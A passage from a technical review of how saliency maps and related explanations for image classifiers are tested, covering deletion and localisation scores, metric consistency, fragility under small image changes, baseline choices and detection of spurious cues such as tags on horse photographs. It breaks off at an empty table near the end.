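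That is correct, but it doesn't make every improvement spurious. Turning an upside-down heatmap the right way up adds no information either, and a good test should give the corrected heatmap a higher score. Blurring can also improve the order of the pixels by averaging out noise. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because that comparison had no information to bring out.

### Agreement with a person's annotation

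Localisation scores don't alter the image at all. They compare the map with an area that a person has marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box around the object. Other scores use the whole map. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, define the background fraction as

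(importance outside the object) / (importance in the whole image)

Another measure is the average importance around marked parts of a bird, such as its beak, divided by the average over the rest of the bird. A ratio above 1 means that the map gives those parts more importance, on average, than the rest of the bird.

These scores measure how closely the map matches a person's judgement of where the object is. Suppose a model recognises dogs mainly by the grass around them. A faithful map that puts 70% of the importance on the grass has a background fraction of 0.7, which counts as poor, while a map that wrongly puts all the importance on the dog gets a perfect 0. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection using a classifier that recognises a car by the road.

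Conversely, an unfaithful map may match the object well even though the model relies on the surroundings, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out. Kibria and Lafond use localisation scores to compare two ways of training a bird classifier, and take a lower background fraction to mean that the network relies less on the background. This follows only if the maps are faithful. Kibria and Lafond also ran removal tests, which provide some separate evidence.

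Localisation scores also need to be compared with chance. If a dog fills 80% of a photograph, a map with the same value everywhere has a background fraction of only 0.2. Objects also tend to be near the middle of photographs, so a map that always marks the centre will score many hits.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid relying on annotations by building the images or networks themselves, so that they know more about which regions affect the output. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and software can draw the same bird without one of them. Removing a part this way leaves no grey square in the picture and never turns the bird into another species. Researchers know where every part is, but they still have to measure how much a particular network depends on each one.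 They do this by recording how far the network's score falls when the part is removed, and they can then compare these values with an explanation.

Another approach joins several photographs into a mosaic. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses four, two of which show the class to be explained. One of its scores, precision, is the share of positive importance that falls on those two. If a map for "tabby cat" has a total positive importance of 80, of which 60 is in the two cat photographs, its precision is 0.75. A map of random values would have a precision of about 0.5.

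The test assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. This is reasonable for cats and sports cars but less so for two similar breeds of mountain dog, which Fresz and colleagues also tested. They describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, in which each photograph in the mosaic has its own output layer that receives nothing from the others, so any importance a map gives to the other photographs must be an error. Even this design can only show whether a map marks the right photograph, not the right pixels within it. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single marked pixel could get a perfect result.

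For maps with negative values, Fresz and colleagues also computed specificity, the share of the importance assigned to the other photographs in the mosaic that is negative. B-cos networks, which produce their own saliency maps, had high precision but a specificity near zero because they gave almost no negative values. Integrated gradients was mostly close to random. Based on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP, although no method had an average specificity above 0.6 on a ResNet-50.

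### How much depends on the filling and the network

Two studies from 2026 show how much the results of deletion tests depend on how the test is done. Poolpol and colleagues tested a transformer on 116 breast MRI samples, each labelled as no lesion, benign lesion or malignant lesion. They computed deletion scores with three fillings: black, white and the lowest brightness in each scan. In a fourth test, they removed the patches by blocking attention to them. Lower scores are better.

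| Method | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Patches dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black filling, every method scored within about 0.01 of the random order, so a study that used only black would have concluded that none of these maps was better than random. When the patches were dropped instead of filled, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed fillings to unfamiliar images. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because their white filling was as far outside the normal range of brightness as their black and still showed differences between the methods. Black may have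 pushed the model's confidence to about the same level whichever patches it covered.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on the filling, but the same two methods had the lowest values in all four tests. Their lead over the random order changed most. The study used only one network, which was just 57% accurate, so these two methods may not do best on other networks.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. The images are small grids that show which chips on a wafer failed. The researchers explained each network both with a method suited to its design and with RISE. The table gives deletion scores for 198 wafers.

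| Network and method | Zero filling | Blur filling | RISE, zero filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With zero filling, the transformer ViT-Tiny had by far the best score of the four models, each tested with its own method, and the order was the same in three separate training runs. With blur, the ResNet18 came first and ViT-Tiny third. Zero is a natural filling here because it already represents the area outside the wafer. Blurring a small cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise.

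RISE scored about 0.1 on all four networks, which suggests that the large differences with zero filling came from the explanation methods. RISE also had an advantage because it finds important regions by setting parts of the image to zero, much as the deletion test does.

The results changed again on photographs of manufactured products. On three of the four networks, Grad-CAM now had a better deletion score than RISE (0.413 against 0.886 on the ResNet18, for example). Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own methods (0.770), yet its maps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others, where 1 would be a perfect match).

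Comparing deletion scores between networks is also risky, because one network may lose confidence faster than another no matter what is removed. Even on a single network, the score for removing regions in random order can depend heavily on the filling used to replace them, as it did in the breast MRI study. A deletion score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for a random order on the same network with the same filling.

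### Is the map at fault, or the classifier?

A poor localisation score can come from a bad map or from a classifier that doesn't use the marked object. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate the two for mammograms. Dense breast tissue looks white, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. Jaheen tested whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts, using 1,345 mammograms on which radiologists had outlined cancers. The maps came from applying Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a sliding blurred square to three types of convolutional network.

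The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. A second score compares the importance per pixel inside and outside the cancer:

log₂ (importance per pixel in the cancer / importance per pixel in the rest of the breast)

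A map with the same value everywhere scores 0 whatever the size of the cancer. If a cancer covers 1% of the breast and gets 10% of the importance, it has 11 times as much per pixel as the rest, which gives a score of about 3.5 bits. (The actual formula also mixes in 1% of a uniform map, so that a cancer with no importance still gets a finite score.)

| Map | Score in dense breasts minus score in others | After adjusting for differences between the cases |
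|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Sliding square | −1.27 | −0.56 |
| Bright-spot detector, no classifier | −0.44 | – |

The bright-spot detector marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It too did worse in dense breasts, so part of the difference comes from the images. The difference was larger for all three saliency methods than for the detector, but only the sliding square's remained significantly larger after correction for the number of tests. When Jaheen replaced the learned weights with random ones, the difference disappeared for Grad-CAM, and for integrated gradients on the one network tested. This suggests that the difference depends on what the networks had learned.

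Jaheen then filled in each cancer from the surrounding tissue and measured how much the classifiers' scores fell, compared with filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts than in other breasts. A faithful map should mark the cancer less strongly in dense breasts, so some of the poor localisation probably reflected what the classifiers relied on rather than errors in the maps.

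Much of the remaining difference came from the kinds of cancer in each group. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that all three methods located less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other factors, the difference remained significant only for the sliding square, and most of it came from one type of network. When the adjustment could vary between methods, none of the differences was significant.

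These comparisons concern the difference between two groups of patients. To test the overall quality of the maps, Jaheen used a version of ROAD. In 94 to 99% of images, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the classifier's score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones first. The maps therefore contained some correct information about what the classifiers used, although doing better than the reverse order is a low standard.

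### Are the tests themselves reliable?

A test is of little use for choosing a method if it prefers one method on the first photograph and another on the second. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrowed a way of measuring this from psychology, where researchers check whether several examiners agree about the same person. Each photograph plays the part of an examiner and ranks the saliency methods. Krippendorff's alpha then compares the disagreement between these rankings with the disagreement that chance would produce:

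α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If all the photographs rank the methods in the same order, α is 1. If they disagree 60% as much as random rankings would, α is 0.4. When α is low, the results so far are little help in predicting which method will come first on the next photograph.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) reports that an earlier study with this measure found significant inconsistencies in the rankings, and proposes training the classifiers differently to make them more consistent. That may help researchers compare methods, but not someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

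Fresz and colleagues found better agreement with their mosaics. For precision on a ResNet-50, α was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and cars and 0.71 on ImageNet as a whole. On VGG11, a smaller network, α stayed below 0.6. But their scores usually ranked the methods in different orders, and no method did well on all of them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore measures both each test's consistency and the correlation between tests, to find out which tests measure different things.

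A test can also be consistent without measuring faithfulness. A test that scored maps only by how blurry they are would rank the methods in nearly the same order on every photograph, so its α would be close to 1. This is a practical concern because smoothness is strongly linked to ROAR results.

No saliency method was consistently the best across these tests. Grad-CAM did well on breast MRI, on most of the networks for product photographs and in one of the ROAR experiments, but poorly on the wafers when the removed regions were filled with zeros. RISE was the best method on the wafers but among the worst on the product photographs. SmoothGrad's rank on the same photographs changed with how the removed regions were filled and the order in which they were removed.

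Anyone explaining a particular classifier should therefore test the candidate methods on that classifier, filling the removed regions in more than one way. Removing random pixels is too weak a comparison for a smooth map, because scattered holes do less damage than a compact hole of the same total area. Removing regions of the same shape from other parts of the image, as Jaheen did, is a fairer comparison.

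## How much does the explanation change when the image, the settings or the training run changes slightly?

A saliency map that does well in removal tests still explains only one photograph, using one choice of settings, for a network from one training run. If a trivial change to any of these produces a very different map, the user needs to know why. Sometimes the change makes the network respond to different pixels, and then a faithful map should change too.

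### Changes too small to see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000, whether the heatmaps came from gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed much less, so a viewer might not notice.

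They then changed the image in 300 small steps, each in the direction that altered the map most, and kept only results that left the label unchanged. In a photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the importance to a cloud above the truck, while the network still labelled the image "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the whole map in advance. Their search changes the photograph x into a similar photograph x′ that minimises

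‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, h* is the map they want, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. The search worked for all six methods they tried on a VGG-16 network, including guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images for each. Every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

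Both searches use the network's gradients and take hundreds or thousands of steps, so they matter mainly when someone has a reason to mislead. The random noise result matters in more cases, because cameras and image compression also change pixels slightly, though usually by less than 8.

### Why the map moves when the score doesn't

On a hiking map, the steepest way uphill is at right angles to the contour line. All the images with the same score as a given image also form a contour, and the gradient at that image is at right angles to it. Where the contour bends sharply, moving a short way along it changes the gradient's direction but not the score.

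An extreme example of this is a network that takes two pixels and outputs the larger value as its score, which it can compute as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The score's contours are right-angled corners.

| | Pixels 0.51 and 0.50 | Pixels 0.50 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.51, 0 | 0, 0.51 |
| Shapley value, black baseline | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.26 |

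The gradient and integrated gradients move all the importance from one pixel to the other, although neither pixel changed by more than 0.01. Shapley values hardly change, because they also include what each pixel would contribute without the other.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. It applies to networks that replace the ReLU with a rounded version, softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which has a sharper bend when β is larger. For two nearby images p and q with the same score,

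‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the images along the contour, λ is the contour's sharpest curvature, and C depends on the weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain that large images make the problem worse because many tiny changes add up. If a unit has d weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the unit's total by ε√d. That is 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image and 388ε for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In their experiments, maps for CIFAR-10 images were more stable than maps for larger images. If the network had only one unit, such a change would also move the score. In a deeper network, the direction that changes the map most is often nearly at right angles to the one that changes the score most, so an attacker can alter one without the other.

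Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network is fragile, and that the methods correctly measure its sensitivity at both images. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it is less help to a doctor who wants to know what a diagnosis was based on, because the answer depends on changes nobody can see.

### Adding a constant to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the change, which gave a second network with the same weights and predictions.

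For example, suppose a classifier has weights of 2 and 3, and the image is one white pixel and one black pixel, (1, 0). The score is 2. After the shift, the image is (0, −1) and the constant is 5, so the score is 0 − 3 + 5 = 2 again. The gradient is (2, 3) both times, but gradient times input goes from (2, 0) to (0, −3).

For the digits, too, maps from gradients and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. Integrated gradients maps with a black baseline did not change, because the baseline shifted from 0 to −1 along with the images. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checked pattern to the images instead of a single number, the checks appeared in the integrated gradients maps from both baselines.

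One reply is that the shift changed what the baseline meant. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that gradient times input and LRP can be read as using a baseline of zero. Zero meant black before the shift and white after it, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use temperature to illustrate the remedy, which is to convert the baseline along with the input. The explanation then shouldn't depend on whether the model receives Celsius or Fahrenheit.

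Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiment and shifted the zero baseline along with the images. The map then stayed the same for a uniform shift, but Tan reports that it still changed for a cross-shaped one. The change in the map probably came from the set-up of the experiment, because integrated gradients depends only on the difference between the image and the baseline, x − x′, and on the gradients along the line between them. If the first layer exactly cancels a shift of any shape, neither the difference nor the gradients change.

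The shift experiment is best taken as a warning about unstated baselines. Image software often subtracts an average colour before classification, so a pixel value of zero then means that colour instead of black.

### Settings and random seeds

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The sliding-square method was especially sensitive to the size of the square. They drew tennis balls 19 and 84 pixels wide on a black background and tried squares from 5 to 53 pixels wide. The map was blank when the square was much smaller than the ball, because it hid too little to affect the score, and marked an area larger than the ball when the square was much larger. To choose a size, a user therefore needs to know how large the relevant object is.

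When the square's width changed by only one pixel, the maps looked almost identical, but their scores for locating the object varied by about 10% of the average. Such scores often involve a threshold, which can turn a small difference in the map into a large difference in the marked area.

LIME's maps changed with the number of altered copies and with the random seed, the number that determines which segments LIME hides in each copy. The masks found by Fong and Vedaldi's search changed with the blur radius, the number of steps and, when the search started from a random mask, the seed. SmoothGrad's maps changed with the noise level and the number of noisy copies, although maps made from 50 and 800 copies could look much the same.

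Some settings affect average results far more than others. Bansal and colleagues found that changing LIME's number of segments made its average insertion score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did. For the mask search, the number of steps mattered 74 times as much as the seed. These ratios understate the seed's effect on a single map, because random differences between maps largely cancel in an average over 1,735 photographs. Someone with one photograph should therefore run LIME several times. Fixing the seed would hide the variation by producing the same map every time.

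The baseline for integrated gradients is a setting too. With a black baseline, the map of a killer whale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) leaves out the black parts of the whale. The article tries four alternatives, and each brings its own bias:

- The image farthest from the photograph gives every pixel some distance to travel, but it contains the photograph's own outlines.
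- A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, and so highlights fine detail.
- Uniform random noise leaves gaps wherever a random value happens to be close to the real pixel.
- Noise centred on the photograph has the same problem, and its strength is a further setting.

Averaging over many noisy baselines removes the random gaps but not always the blind spot. For a classifier that is a weighted sum, the average of (x − x′)w over all values of x′ from 0 to 1 is (x − 0.5)w. A mid-grey baseline gives the same result, so mid-grey pixels get zero.

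Tan chooses the baseline by searching for an input that makes the network's class probabilities as even as possible. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) similarly describes a neutral baseline as one on the boundary between classes. On artificial data where Tan knew which inputs mattered, integrated gradients were most accurate when the baseline was near the one with the most even probabilities. The right answer wasn't known for MNIST, so Tan compared the maps with a combination of other explanations, which is much weaker evidence.

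### Equally accurate networks

Two training runs on the same photographs can produce networks that are equally accurate but work differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as models trained on the same data with about the same performance. If every cat in the training set shows both ears, one network might learn to use the left ear and another the right. They would agree on every such photograph, but faithful heatmaps for the two networks would highlight different ears.

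*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made identical predictions but assigned conflicting importance to their inputs. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) finds many nearly optimal versions of ProtoPNet for the same task, so the prototypes in one version may be only one of several workable sets. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) suggests checking how much the explanations vary by retraining such networks with different starting weights or image order and comparing the results.

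*AtomEx* (2026) trains a simpler model to imitate a vision transformer, explains the imitation with groups of pixels, and measures how much those groups vary between training runs of the simpler model. Three runs with different seeds all imitated the transformer closely, with scores between 97% and 99.8%. Of the pixels that two runs both counted in favour of a class, 73% lay in matching groups for beagles and 87% for school buses. When the second run's groups came from a different photograph, the figures were 29% and 35%.

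The groups were therefore fairly stable, but this measure leaves out pixels that only one of the runs counted, which is where the runs disagreed most. The transformer also stayed the same throughout, so the result only describes retraining the explainer. There is little evidence here on how much a heatmap changes when the classifier itself is retrained.

### Different methods on the same photograph

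Explanation methods can disagree even when the image, the network and the settings are fixed, as they did for the two-ear classifier. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to know which method to trust in a real network.

In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study, heatmaps from different methods varied more on a scan without a lesion than on a malignant one. On the scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout drew noticeably different maps, even though their overall deletion scores were the same. They judged the maps by eye on a few examples, so the study gives no rate of disagreement. It does show that equal average scores don't make two methods interchangeable on a particular scan.

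### Do the nearest training images stay the same?

A list of nearest training images can also change while the score stays the same. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the test image at (0.5, 0.9) was nearest to A, a dog at (0.1, 0.9). Moving the test image to (0.5, 0.6) makes B, a cat at (0.5, 0.2), the nearest, but the "cat" score does not change because the classifier ignores the second coordinate.

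If the test image's embedding moves by a distance r, its distance to any training image changes by at most r, so two training images can swap places in the ranking only if their distances differ by no more than 2r. If the nearest images are at distances of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, a movement of 0.1 could reorder all three. Displaying the distances would let a user see how close the ranking was.

Tests by Hanawa and colleagues showed that the choice of layer and distance measure also matters. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that explanations obtained with different distance measures may not be interchangeable, even when the models perform about equally well. Its explanations come from altering inputs, though, rather than from retrieving neighbours.

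The closest measurements for adversarial images test the stability of influence functions, not their accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues retrained the last layer of an Inception network to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 training images. They altered 200 test images to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. With changes of up to 8 per colour value, only two of the top five training images remained in the top five on average. One sunflower was classified more confidently than before, but its most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random noise changed the ranking much less, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the original.

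Khadivpour and colleagues tested their own method, which selects the images that changed the weights most, on three networks trained on MNIST with different seeds. The networks shared some of the selected images, but each also had its own. The researchers count this as a success, since different training runs should have different histories.

Neither experiment retrieved neighbours by embedding, so there is also little evidence on how retraining or adversarial changes affect lists of neighbours. Anyone who relies on these lists can train the network twice and count how many of the displayed images reappear. For influence estimates, even choosing the settings can take a lot of computation. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) used 50 retrained models to score the settings of methods such as TRAK and TracIn.

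### Making maps more stable

The remedy that needs the least computation changes only the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus when computing the map, but leave the network unchanged when it makes predictions. Setting the softplus parameter β to about 1 worked well and often recovered the original map from a manipulated image. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed map, though with less success.

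Smoothing also changes what the map measures. In the network that outputs the larger of two pixels, smoothing with a β of 1 gives both pixels a value of about ½ at (0.51, 0.50) and at (0.50, 0.51), so the jump disappears. But at (0.9, 0.1) it gives the second pixel 0.31, although small changes to that pixel don't affect the unsmoothed network's score.

Another approach is to train a smoother network. In adversarial training, the network learns to give the right label to images that have been slightly altered to cause mistakes. Bansal and colleagues compared gradient maps before and after adding noise to the photographs. By rank correlation, the maps of adversarially trained networks were about 36 times as similar as those of ordinary networks, so the ordinary networks' maps must have had almost no correlation before and after the noise. Adversarial training also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50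 from 76% to 56%. It didn't consistently stabilise LIME, which hides whole segments of the image instead of adding fine noise.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trains against changes to the map itself and reports more stable maps on MNIST with little effect on accuracy. However, MNIST is an easy task, and accuracy can fall much more on photographs.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a filter placed after an early block of the network's layers. The filter blurs each channel's grid, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original grids. This is meant to remove fine fluctuations that would make the gradient change abruptly.

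One measure of stability compares maps before and after adding noise to the image. Adversarial training and the filter both improved stability on this measure. A second measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower values are better.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
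| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 gradients | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette gradients | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Rating for sufficient information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating for trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training made the second measure worse, and the filter only partly offset this. In the paper's main results, ordinary training still did better in all six combinations of dataset and method, but a later table gives a different value for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 that would reverse one of the six. Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training also makes the class scores steadier, so the same change in the map produces a higher value.

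The ratings come from 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each judged gradient maps for 20 images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, without knowing which network had produced each map. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the maps from the network with the filter as the easiest to understand, 27% chose those from plain adversarial training and 15% chose those from ordinary training.

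These are judgments of plausibility, and trust did not track accuracy. Participants said they trusted the classifications more when the maps came from the adversarially trained networks, even though those networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on both datasets. Bhusal and colleagues also ran the removal test ROAD, in which maps from the network with the filter mostly did as well as or better than maps from the ordinary one. But these maps explain a different classifier, so they can't be used to explain an ordinary network already in use.

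### Stable maps that say little about the network

An explanation that put the same red disc in the middle of every photograph would be perfectly stable, but it would show nothing about the classifier. This problem is harder to spot in real methods. Guided backpropagation passed the test of Kindermans and colleagues, but its maps also hardly change when random weights replace the learned ones.

Smoothing can also make different networks look alike. Bansal and colleagues compared maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 with gradient maps for an adversarially trained one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.24 when the ordinary network's map was a plain gradient and 0.38 when it came from guided backpropagation. Using more noisy copies in SmoothGrad also increased the similarity, by up to 1.4 times. Some of the similarity may be real, since both networks recognise the same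 object, but the increases came from the explanation method, because neither network had changed.

*COSE* (2023) therefore scores two properties together. If a change to the image leaves the prediction unaffected, the map should stay the same or move with the object. If the model's output changes, the map should change too. The paper finds that these requirements often conflict. The red disc would meet the first requirement perfectly for any change that leaves the object in place, but fail the second completely.

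## Can these explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

A false cue is a feature that often appears with the label in the training images but isn't what the label means, such as snow in photographs of huskies. A classifier that relies on one can do well on test images from the same collection and fail on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps have exposed several such classifiers, usually because someone noticed an odd highlight in an image that contained the cue, but finding a cue that nobody suspects is much harder.

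### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses well. LRP heatmaps marked the horse and rider for the neural network but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and nobody had noticed that such tags were typical of horse photographs.

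The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits provide much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, although the heatmap suggested what to edit.

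Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For the horses, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also revealed that the neural network partly identified aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this false cue when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

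### Predicting what a biased classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people learn a classifier's rule. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the classifier had misclassified half of the images shown, so knowing the animals did not help participants predict its answers.

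The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer in the third round. The uninformative map came from a method that doesn't use the classifier.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
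| Sliding square | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, the sliding square and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the husky classifier. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would be useful, so a lack of faithfulness probably doesn't explain the failure.

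Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look but not what to look for. Someone who sees the background highlighted can guess that the model associates snow with "husky", because snow and grass look different. A highlight on a fox's ears leaves open whether their size, shape or colour matters. The study found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks, but the explanation fits what a saliency map contains, which is one number for each location in the image.

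### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a false cue into their training images. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network also sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

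Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 methods with two reference maps, using the similarity index SSIM. The first reference put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The second reference was each method's own map of the background without the animal, and all the scores were between 0.78 and 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues take both results as evidence that the maps reveal the cue. The second result is weak evidence because it compares each method with itself, and even an edge detector would draw nearly the same background with and without the animal. The first result is more convincing, but it supports only thirteen of the methods.

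The maps did not help find mislabelled training images. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same photograph from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The two maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, then said whether they would recommend each classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

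| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw maps for the background classifier said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A classifier that relies on a false cue may make few visible mistakes until it is used outside the laboratory, so its users can't count on seeing such mistakes beforehand. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) similarly found that artificial maps designed to reveal the answer helped more people describe a model's fault, but did not significantly improve their choices between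 two models.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know where to look, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a cue to the training images of a single class. The images were hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

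To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did for any cue or class. They then measured the similarity between maps, again with SSIM. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
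|---|---|---|---|---|
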